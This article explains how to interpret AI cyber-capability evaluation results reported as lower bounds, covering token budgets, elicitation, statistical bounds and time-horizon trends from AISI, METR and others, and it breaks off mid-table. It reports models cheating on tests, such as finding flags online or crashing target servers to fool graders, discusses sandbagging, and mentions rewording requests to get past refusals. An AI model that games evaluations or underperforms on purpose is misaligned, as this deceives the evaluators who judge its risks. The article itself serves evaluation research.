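# How far to trust AI cyber-capability results reported as lower bounds

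## What a lower bound says and what it leaves open

An AI cyber-capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can carry out offensive computer security work, such as finding a flaw in a program, exploiting it, or moving from one machine in a network to the next. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and so do public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Some developers and governments have also set capability thresholds at which they have said they will take further measures, and they use test results to judge whether a model has reached one.

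Evaluators often report cyber-capability results as lower bounds, meaning that the model managed at least this much with the tools and budget it had. The term covers claims of quite different strength. Some will hold however much testing improves, but others might not hold if the same test were rerun next week.

### What the tests consist of

The smallest unit is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained exercise in which the model must recover a hidden string, the flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes tests in which the flag is a sequence of letters and numbers somewhere inside a simulated environment, and the model finds it by, for example, reverse-engineering compiled code. Scoring is easy because the string either matches or doesn't. A cyber range is a larger test that uses a simulated computer network, where an attack of many steps can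 run safely. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. A model can earn partial credit on a range for the steps it completes.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs an agent scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work over many steps. The scaffold that McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used for their main experiment also replaced older parts of the record with a summary once it passed 130,000 tokens, so that the model could keep going. (A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one.)

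Each run has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may process before the run stops. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post written with the security company Irregular, caps keep tests affordable and comparable, and evaluators assumed that a larger budget would change little. That was roughly true for older models, which lost track of their state or failed to recover from mistakes. At a cap of 50 million tokens, a single run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, but testing becomes expensive when evaluators run many tasks many times.

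A capability curve plots measured success against the compute the model was allowed to use. McFadyen and colleagues build theirs by scoring each run zero until the token count at which it first succeeds and one from there on, then averaging over runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) builds a similar curve for Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, but measures the budget in money. It counts a challenge as solved at a given budget only if the cost of the model's tokens stayed within that budget.

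Evaluators also express results in human time. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. To calculate it, the evaluator assigns each task a duration, fits a curve of success against duration, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses the chosen probability. Some of the assigned durations are uncertain. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, human experts had made timed attempts at a little over a third of the tasks, and the other durations were expert guesses. The doubling time is how long the fitted horizon of the best models takes to double.

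### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A model's success rate depends on how someone runs it. Write s(m) for the rate at which a model solves a given task under method m, where m covers the scaffold, the prompts, the token budget, the number of attempts and any further training. For risk, what matters is the best result anyone could get: the maximum of s(m) over the whole set M of available methods. An evaluator tries only a small part of that set; call it T. The best member of the part cannot beat the best member of the whole:

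max over T of s(m) ≤ max over M of s(m)

The left-hand side is a floor, or lower bound. Nobody knows the right-hand side, so the gap between the two is unmeasured. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, means searching M well. A genuine success shows that some method works, even if later attempts fail, while a failure shows only that one method did not work on one occasion.

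A model's actual capability can be far above a reported lower bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites GPT-4 Turbo's results on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. The model first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a kind of memory error). Project Naptime then put the same model into a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Allowing several attempts also changes the scoring rule, so the cleaner comparison is 5% against 71%, a fourteenfold increase with no change to the model.

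Improving an agent also doesn't need much money. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical adversary eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, or the equivalent, to improve an agent without outside help. The agent's performance on a set of capture-the-flag tasks rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

The idea predates these cyber results. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published cases in which a finished model was improved with tools, better prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, or fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on better data. They expressed each gain as C′/C, where C is the compute used to train the improved model and C′ is the estimated compute a plain model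 would need to reach the same score. The gain was above 5 for most of the techniques and above 20 for some, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They ran no experiments of their own and placed little confidence in any single figure, but their policy conclusion depends only on the rough size of the gains. They proposed a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a capability level below the one considered hazardous.

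AISI has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and its working practice reflects the same worry. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives its researchers a checklist: set a baseline, run a pilot, repair gross scaffold failures, try every prompting technique that might help, and report negative results too. It also notes that attackers differ in skill and computing power, so M is a different set for an amateur than for an intelligence service.

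For an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, M keeps growing after release because it includes every modification anyone will ever make. A floor measured on release day stays true but may become less informative over time. The floor also applies only to the checkpoint (saved version of the model) that was tested, and several checkpoints may share a product name. AISI found stronger cyber results in a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview than in the one it tested first.

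### Floor, conditional estimate, censored result, ceiling

Suppose a model gets ten runs, each capped at 2.5 million tokens, at a capture-the-flag task that takes an expert six hours. Three runs find the flag, and the other seven hit the cap without finding it. An evaluator could report this in at least four ways.

The claim that this checkpoint can solve this task is a lower bound. It holds as long as the three successes were genuine and the task tests what it is meant to test.

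"It solves the task about 30% of the time" is a conditional estimate that holds only for the stated budget, tools, tasks and scoring rule. Ten more runs might give 20% or 50%, and a different scaffold could change the rate by an unknown amount. AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good example of how to state the conditions. In AISI's own testing setup, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that they resemble the tasks in the suite. Quoting the 16-minute figure without these conditions makes a claim about the model that nobody has measured.

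The seven unfinished runs are censored results. The test's limits ended the measurement early, so we know only that the value lies beyond the cutoff, as in a medical study that ends while some of the patients are still alive. Here the value is the number of tokens needed to reach a solution, which is more than 2.5 million and possibly infinite. Some of these runs may have needed only more tokens to succeed, but the data do not show this. McFadyen and colleagues call scores of this kind "budget-censored lower bounds". Censoring also happens when a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks in a suite. Its time horizon then lies somewhere beyond those tasks, but the suite cannot measure how far.

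"It cannot do better than 30%" is a claim about an upper bound, and the ten runs don't support it. Supporting it would take evidence that better methods would not have raised the score. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot currently provide this evidence, because there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has elicited a model optimally. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* treated this point as widely accepted, adding that a claim of inability is "only as good as the effort spent asking".

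A flat capability curve is some evidence of this kind. McFadyen and colleagues measure flatness by dividing the gain from the last doubling of the token budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30), which gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve that rises from 57% to 60% over the last doubling is still climbing at about 10 points per tenfold increase. They describe a rate below 1 point as weak remaining growth. But they warn that a plateau can come from a turn limit, a timeout or a clumsy scaffold, in which case the curve would rise again under a different setup. An evaluator can therefore conclude from a flat curve only that more tokens in the same setup won't help much.

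Even Barnett and Thiergart accept a weaker sort of ceiling in principle. If the evaluators are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities, the attackers presumably cannot get anything the evaluators could not. The evaluators might have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task, while good security keeps the weights out of everyone else's hands. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that any evaluation of the time met these conditions. But a developer has to make this argument when it says that a model stays below a threshold, so its claim depends on how its evaluators compare with the attackers.

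### What ten runs can show

Three successes in ten do not establish a rate of 30%, or even a floor of 30%, because luck may have helped. The standard remedy is the exact binomial bound of Clopper and Pearson, from 1934, which *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars for small language-model tests, describes in its two-sided form. For a floor only one side matters. One looks for the success rate p at which a result this good or better would turn up just 5% of the time:

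P(3 or more successes in 10 | p) = 0.05

The solution is p = 0.087, so three successes in ten support, with one-sided 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 8.7% under the test conditions. One success in ten supports a lower bound of only 0.5%. It still proves that success is possible, which may be all that a threshold requires, but it gives almost no information about how often the model would succeed. McFadyen and colleagues guard against such flukes by counting a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solve it.

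With no successes at all, the lower bound is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) meets this in a different setting, where it samples for harmful outputs, finds none, and gets only that trivial bound. The informative side is then the upper one:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

Ten failures in ten attempts rule out only success rates above 25.9%, so a model that succeeds one time in five could still produce them. An evaluator needs 59 failures in a row to rule out rates above 5%, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%. These limits apply to s(m) for the one method tested, not to what the model could achieve with other methods.

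Small rates matter more in security than in most uses of AI, because an attacker can often try again. At a rate of 8.7%, twenty independent attempts give an 84% chance of at least one success. (Independence is generous to the attacker, since a failed attempt on a real network may well alert someone.)

Sampling error also makes a common way of reporting elicitation results unreliable. Suppose an evaluator runs twenty scaffolds five times each and publishes the best score. Even if every scaffold has a true success rate of 20%, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds three or more times. The inequality between T and M holds for true rates, but the highest observed rate can be well above all of them. The evaluator therefore has to score the best scaffold on new runs before calling the result a lower bound.

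More runs reduce the sampling error only for the tasks tested. NIST's *New Report*, which presents the agency's February 2026 publication AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If a benchmark has two tasks, and a model always solves one and never solves the other, a thousand runs will show a benchmark accuracy of almost exactly 50%. But as a sample of the wider class, the result is one task solved out of two, which gives an exact lower bound of 2.5% on generalized accuracy. A cyber range is the extreme case, because ten runs on one simulated network still sample only one network.

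### What pushes a score down or up

Refusals make a score too low, as do a tight token budget and a weak scaffold. A model with safety training may decline a task it could perform, but an attacker may get past the refusal by rewording the request, or remove the training from an open-weight model. AISI's researchers reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found quality problems that included refusals and tool-use faults. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds broken infrastructure and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, and notes that a person can clear such obstacles by hand in a few runs but hardly across hundreds of tasks.

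A model may also score below its ability because it is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a model might recognise a hacking test and do this, though they report no case of it in a cyber test. They say fine-tuning may bring out the hidden ability where humans have examples to train on, which excludes any kind of attack that humans have not yet discovered. A larger budget would not fix sandbagging, unlike the other causes.

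A score can also be too high, most obviously because the model cheated, and then it isn't a lower bound. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes two kinds of cheating found in a search of CAISI's old transcripts. In solution contamination, the model gets hold of the answer. On Cybench, some models searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs, and this produced a success in 0.3% of the logs. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. On an internal CAISI benchmark of known vulnerabilities, 4.8% of the logs showed a success due to cheating, for example by crashing the target server with a flood of requests instead of exploiting the vulnerability.

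These percentages are shares of all logs, so even a small one can be a large share of the successes. If a model succeeds in 10% of its runs and half of those successes are crashes, the crashes make up only 5% of all runs, but removing them cuts the success rate to 5%. The percentages are also lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases, so the successes left after subtracting them may not all be valid.

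AISI found that every model it checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five. These attempts did not necessarily succeed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. No one could honestly claim much more than that, and the claim depends on reviewers continuing to recognize the models' cheating.

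A faulty test can inflate an agent's score even when the agent breaks no rules, if a task has an easy solution that its designers overlooked. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that two repairs to the infrastructure and tasks of a public benchmark, also named CVE-Bench, lowered agents' success rates. The old scores were therefore not valid lower bounds on what the same models could do.

AISI's ranges are small, undefended networks, and the attacker starts with initial access. A success there sets a lower bound on performance in the test, but not on success against real networks, where somebody may notice the intrusion and stop it partway through. AISI says its evidence does not show how these capabilities would translate against defended systems, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for evaluations that include active defenders. Test results can also understate success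 against real networks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real settings may allow approaches that the evaluators never tested, and many real networks are less well maintained than a simulated one.

### Why two floors do not give a third

People who follow AI progress mostly want to know how much better a model is than the last one and how fast the frontier is moving. The natural step is to subtract or divide two reported floors. Suppose an older model has a floor of 30% on some test and a newer one has a floor of 50%. Every row below the first is compatible with both floors.

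| | Older model | Newer model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported floors | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 1.7 |
| Possible true values | 45% | 55% | 10 points | 1.2 |
| Possible true values | 32% | 80% | 48 points | 2.5 |
| Possible true values | 70% | 60% | −10 points | 0.9 |

The true gain could be larger or smaller than the 20 points, or even negative. Calculating a minimum gain requires subtracting an upper bound for the older model from the lower bound for the newer one, and evaluations don't provide upper bounds.

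Growth rates calculated from lower bounds can be too low or too high. If the lower bounds on a time horizon are two hours one year and eight hours the next, the horizon seems to have doubled twice, or once every six months. But it doubled only once if the true values were four and eight hours, and four times, or once every three months, if they were two and thirty-two. In practice, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a fitted trend about 60% steeper at a budget of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

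Conditional estimates are comparable when they are made under the same conditions. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing all models with the same protocol and at matched budgets over a wide range. The difference at each budget then measures, with its own sampling error, how much more the newer model achieves with that budget in that setup.

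## The AI Security Institute's short cyber tasks under a token limit

AISI has tested models on the same kind of short cyber task at token budgets that differ by a factor of twenty. Comparing the results gives a rough idea of how much a token cap lowers a model's score and how much it distorts the trend from one model to the next.

### The suite and its cap

AISI's "narrow" suite consists of capture-the-flag tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. It is narrow compared with the cyber ranges, and AISI notes that it covers only some of the capabilities that matter in a real attack.

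Most of the task durations are expert estimates rather than timings, so they may be wrong. If the experts had estimated every task at twice its real length, each reported horizon would be double its true value, but the doubling time would be the same, because the error multiplies early and late horizons equally. Errors that grow with task length would distort the trend too. If experts estimate ten-minute tasks accurately but overestimate ten-hour ones, the newest models' horizons will be too long and the trend too steep. AISI has only a few timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

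AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, partly so that it can compare models from different years under the same limit. The other reason is that AISI can calculate a time horizon only if a model fails often enough for the fitted curve to drop below the chosen success rate, and it found that the best models succeed too often without the cap. The cap and a simple agent scaffold lower success rates to a level the suite can measure, but AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

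The suite has six tasks of eight hours or more. Under the token limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too, so the limit had caused its failures on that task.

AISI's 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies at 80% success, in AISI's setup, under the token cap and for tasks like those in the suite. The simple scaffold and the token cap make the figure too low as a measure of what the model could do. The 80% success rate also makes it too low if the concern is an attacker who can retry until something works. But the figure could be too high if the human durations are wrong or the suite happens to suit language models. Calling the 16 minutes a lower bound would therefore be safe only if the human times were known to be right.

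### Raising the cap to 50 million tokens

In the March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular each ran models released in November 2025 or earlier on part of their own private task sets, with much larger limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one cycle of the model acting and seeing the result. Both kept long runs going by compressing the older parts of the record. The extra budget helped both older and newer models, but helped the newer ones more. Recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the budget evaluators typically allowed.

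About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models. Across the tasks as a whole, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If B is the number of tokens allowed per attempt, then over the range tested

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂ B

where b is the gain from each doubling. AISI offers an illustration in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens reaches 30% at 50 million. That is a little over four and a half doublings, at about 5.4 points each. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The rule can't continue indefinitely, as a success rate stops at 100%, but within its range it explains why a modest cap can look adequate. Adding a million tokens to a budget of 50 million changes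 almost nothing, and an evaluator who tried only that would conclude that the model had reached its limit.

AISI said it could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold rather than the model, though the comparison of models in similar scaffolds suggests that the ability to use a long run depends largely on the model. It also said it had enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

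The technical paper by McFadyen and colleagues reuses AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks for ten models, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each task with up to 50 million tokens, and it learned whether it had solved the task but got no hint of partial progress. Because these results came from earlier testing rather than from the paper's main controlled experiment, the paper uses them to study how scores grow with token budget but excludes them from its comparisons of feedback methods.

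If the capability curve is still rising where the evaluator stopped, the score is a lower bound on what the same setup would achieve with more tokens. All ten models' curves were still rising at 50 million tokens, by the paper's criterion of at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. AISI reports that the latest models scored higher with budgets of 100 million tokens or more.

The criterion is easy to meet, though. Each model attempted each of the 71 tasks five times, for a total of 355 runs, so a single run that first succeeds between 25 and 50 million tokens raises the curve by 0.28 points, or 0.94 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Two such runs are enough to count as continued growth. The curve can't fall, because a run counts as a success from the moment it first solves the task. So the finding that every model was still improving at the cap is solid, but some of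 them may have been improving quite slowly.

Results on HealthBench, a set of medical questions that McFadyen and colleagues also tested, show that scores can plateau as the token budget grows and still rise under a different setup. Raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. But when the researchers scored each run as right or wrong and credited the best answer, letting models submit repeated answers raised the success rate by 14 points over the first submission. Splitting the budget among ten independent attempts and counting the best raised the rate from 50% to 78%. Not all of this gain is usable, because someone without the answer key would still have to pick out the best answer.

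### From two hours to fourteen

Later in 2026, AISI reported that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the time horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 hours at the frontier. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

A short derivation connects these horizons to the capability curve. Suppose that the log-odds of success rise by κ for each unit of ln B and fall by β for each unit of ln t, where t is the task's human duration:

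log-odds of success = α + κ ln B − β ln t

Fixing the success rate at 80% fixes the left-hand side, and solving for t gives a horizon proportional to B raised to the power κ/β. This exponent is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to the budget. AISI's two frontier figures are enough to estimate it:

ln(14/2) / ln(50/2.5) = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

An elasticity of 0.65 means that doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by about 57%, and that doubling the horizon takes about 2.9 times the tokens. Returns diminish as the budget grows, with each hour of human work taking 1.25 million tokens at the lower cap and about 3.6 million at the higher one. The model that went from 40 minutes to 4 hours has a slightly lower elasticity, 0.60. AISI gives only rough horizons, and rounding alone could move the frontier model's 0.65 to between about 0.59 and 0.72. Two data points also don't show that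 the same elasticity holds beyond 50 million tokens.

AISI also publishes its own exponent, but it can't yet serve as an independent check. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared how long each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. It found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but didn't state which quantity is raised to that power. If tokens grow as duration to that power, an hour-long task should need at most 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task. But AISI's examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, a ratio nearer to 1,000. The examples fit better if duration grows as a power of tokens. In that case, 20 times the tokens would reach tasks 8 to 20 times as long, which is not far from the measured 7. AISI describes this work as forthcoming, so the direction remains open.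 The fewest tokens used in any successful run is also a different quantity from the budget needed for 80% success.

The 14-hour figure should also carry a wider margin of error than the 2-hour figure. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May 2026, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI also said that month that horizons became impossible to calculate without the cap. Its later figures come from a penalised logistic fit, which keeps the fitted curve from taking extreme values where the data barely constrain it. When a model solves nearly every task, such a penalty helps determine the task length at which the fitted success rate falls. There is good evidence that the horizon rose, because individual tasks went from unsolved to solved, but the true horizon at 50 million tokens could be shorter or longer than 14 hours.

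### The effect on doubling times

AISI estimates doubling times by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

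AISI checked whether the 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model. When any single model was left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single outlier distorts the estimate much, but the check can't detect a bias that affects every model. The token cap affects all of them, newer ones more than older ones.

AISI found that the trend across models released over the preceding year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. In the time that the horizon takes to double at the lower cap, it grows by a factor of 2^1.6, or about 3, at the higher cap, so the ratio between the two horizons grows by about half. Dividing the 4.7-month doubling time by 1.6 would not give a measured result (2.9 months), because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period and stops before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

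A fixed cap can also exaggerate progress. If a new model solves a task in 2 million tokens and its predecessor needed 5 million, a test capped at 2.5 million records a new success, although both models could do the task. McFadyen and colleagues separate three sources of improvement between generations: solving more tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, and solving them with fewer tokens. They found statistically significant gains of all three kinds on the cyber tasks, with the first two concentrated on the harder tasks. Part of the progress measured under the cap may therefore come from models using fewer tokens. But in AISI's data, the cap evidently hides more progress than it adds, since the trend is steeper when the cap is higher.

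Growth rates also depend on test conditions other than token caps. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated time horizons for models answering without written-out reasoning and found a doubling time of 373 days. METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons mainly on software tasks, had found 182 days for agents with their full range of tools. The two studies also used different sets of tasks, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the missing reasoning.

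### Lyptus Research's rerun

A study by Lyptus Research, an Australian not-for-profit, found a similar budget effect outside AISI. The study applied METR's method to offensive cyber security with the help of ten professional practitioners, according to Peters in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*. Lyptus used 291 tasks, drawing on existing benchmarks including Cybench, and the professionals calibrated the time estimates. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The two best models, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours.

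Those horizons were measured with a budget of 2 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a budget of 10 million. The Lyptus researchers concluded that they were probably still underestimating the rate of progress. The horizon grew 3.4-fold for five times the tokens, an elasticity of about 0.76. This is only a little above the 0.65 from AISI's figures, even though the tasks, budgets and success rates all differ.

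The agreement is less impressive than it first appears. According to an unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the model got a second chance at every failure without risking its earlier successes. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to a task's length, and failures at a given length are pure luck, a second attempt with no extra tokens would raise a 29% success rate to 50% and lengthen the horizon from 3.1 to about 7.5 hours, a factor of 2.4. The larger token budget would then account for only the remaining factor of 1.4. These assumptions overstate the effect of retrying, since a model fails some tasks every time, but they show that part of the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens.

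AISI's curves avoid the problem because McFadyen and colleagues compute the score at every budget from the same runs, so a larger budget never adds an attempt. This works if agents behave the same way whatever their limit. An agent that knew it had little of its budget left might hurry, but the agents in *Beyond Success Rate* don't know their token or cost budgets, so their behavior shouldn't depend on the limit.

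Like AISI's 14-hour horizon, the 10.5-hour horizon is well beyond the longest task measured, which takes about 6.8 hours according to the unsigned summary. Lyptus's result is good independent evidence that a cap of 2 million tokens hid successes, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect.

### Would an attacker spend that much?

Published costs suggest that a budget of 50 million tokens is realistic for an attacker on most of the tasks. AISI's runs averaged about $10 at that limit. AISI reports that Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few of the harder challenges approaching $100. On its cyber ranges, AISI also found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens required no specific technical sophistication from the operator.

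An attacker cares more about the cost of a success than the cost of a run, since failed runs cost money too. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At an average of $10 per run, a 30% success rate gives about $33 per success and a 5% rate gives $200. Hard tasks have both expensive runs and low success rates. But even at $60 a run, which is more than any of AISI's runs cost, a 5% success rate gives $1,200 per success, less than the $1,400 a human expert would cost for 14 hours of work at an assumed $100 an hour.

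Cost per success usually falls and then rises as the token budget for each run grows. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so the cost of many failures is spread over few successes. If the budget is very large, money goes to runs that went wrong long before they stopped. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. In an invented example, 100 runs produce 5 successes within 10 million tokens, 20 within 25 million and 25 within 50 million. The runs use roughly 200 million tokens per success with the first budget, 115 million with the second and 170 million with the third. An attacker who wanted the most successes for the money would stop each unsuccessful run at 25 million tokens and start another.

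AISI suggests that evaluators look for this low point to get the best capability estimate without overspending. This is sensible for economical testing, but the low point doesn't mark the limit of capability, since five runs in the example succeeded only after it. If all five were on one target that is never compromised in shorter runs, an attacker who needs that target has to pay for the longer runs, which a well-funded attacker will do.

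The objection is stronger for attackers with little money, or with many targets and no preference among them. Scores at small budgets describe these attackers better. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that the high end of a capability curve is informative about well-resourced actors and the low end about how accessible a capability is. This distinction blurs as token prices fall, because a run that only a rich attacker can afford this year may be cheap in two years. A token budget also leaves out how long an attack takes and the risk of discovery along the way, and the suite measures neither. An attacker who could easily afford 50 million tokens might run out of time or be discovered before using them.

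### Does the effect extend beyond cyber tasks?

The steady gains from larger budgets don't appear on every benchmark. The table gives the average gains McFadyen and colleagues measured on five other benchmarks when they raised the budget from the top of the usual published range to their own cap. The last column, calculated from these figures, converts each gain to a common scale.

| Benchmark | Subject | Budget increase | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
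|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose steeply relative to the increase in budget, which was barely a third, though the gain in points was small. HealthBench is the clear exception, since all six models tested on it plateaued within the usual budget. SWE-Bench Pro also comes close to a plateau, though its usual budget is already large. The FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems and varied greatly between models.

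AISI had itself raised this doubt in March, noting that METR's results suggest larger token budgets may not keep improving performance on all software engineering tasks. Very large budgets do help on some of them. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not.

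AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can run an exploit to see whether it works, but a model answering a medical question has no comparable test. If this is right, the results on short cyber tasks should carry over to other offensive work with quick, clear feedback, and less well to work where an attacker learns late or never whether a step succeeded. The explanation fits the pattern in the table, but AISI proposed it after the results, and nobody has yet tested it by changing only the feedback on a cyber task.

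How an evaluator divides a large token budget can also affect the score. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which studied coding and optimisation tasks outside cyber security, found that after an agent's record has been compressed a few times, continuing the run improves performance no faster than making independent fresh attempts. On one packing problem with 100 million tokens, three sessions did better than either one long session or ten short ones. If cyber agents behave similarly, a single run may not be the best use of 50 million tokens, which is another reason to treat AISI's higher scores as lower bounds.

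Newer models do better on average and gain more from large budgets, but AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Some of these declines may be noise. If two models each have a 60% chance of solving a task and make five attempts apiece, the second will score lower than the first about 37% of the time. AISI describes its analysis as forthcoming, so it is too early to say how many of the declines are real. If a fair number are, the newest model's score is a poor lower bound on what attackers can do, since they can use an older model for the tasks it does better. A tighter lower bound would take the best model for each task and confirm its score on new runs.

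## METR's time horizons at the edge of the test and with cheating

AISI's 14-hour horizon is longer than the longest task in its suite, and METR has had the same problem with a larger suite. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its horizons are only indirect evidence about hacking. But METR has published its fitting method, and its doubts about that method, in unusual detail. The two difficulties METR faces, a shortage of long tasks and models that cheat, also affect cyber tests.

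### How METR fits a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. To calculate one, METR first needs a human duration for each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and for most of them it can take the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of the task's duration. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which is easiest to read in terms of odds:

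odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the human duration of the task, and h and β are the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. At t = h the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.6.

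METR computes the confidence interval by refitting the curve to many resamples of the data. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar exercises. Each resample draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. The interval therefore reflects chance variation in both the choice of tasks and the runs.

A 50% horizon doesn't mean the model has an even chance at every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only on the mixed third.

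### Why the upper end has no limit

Failures on long tasks keep a fitted horizon finite. If a model solves every task in the suite, a longer horizon always makes the data more probable, whatever the slope, so the best fit is an infinite horizon. If it fails a few long tasks, the fitted horizon is finite but depends heavily on those few tasks.

Suppose a model solves 95% of one-hour tasks, and the curve must pass through that point and the model's success rate on 16-hour tasks.

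| Success on 16-hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 60% | 25 hours |
| 80% | 189 hours |
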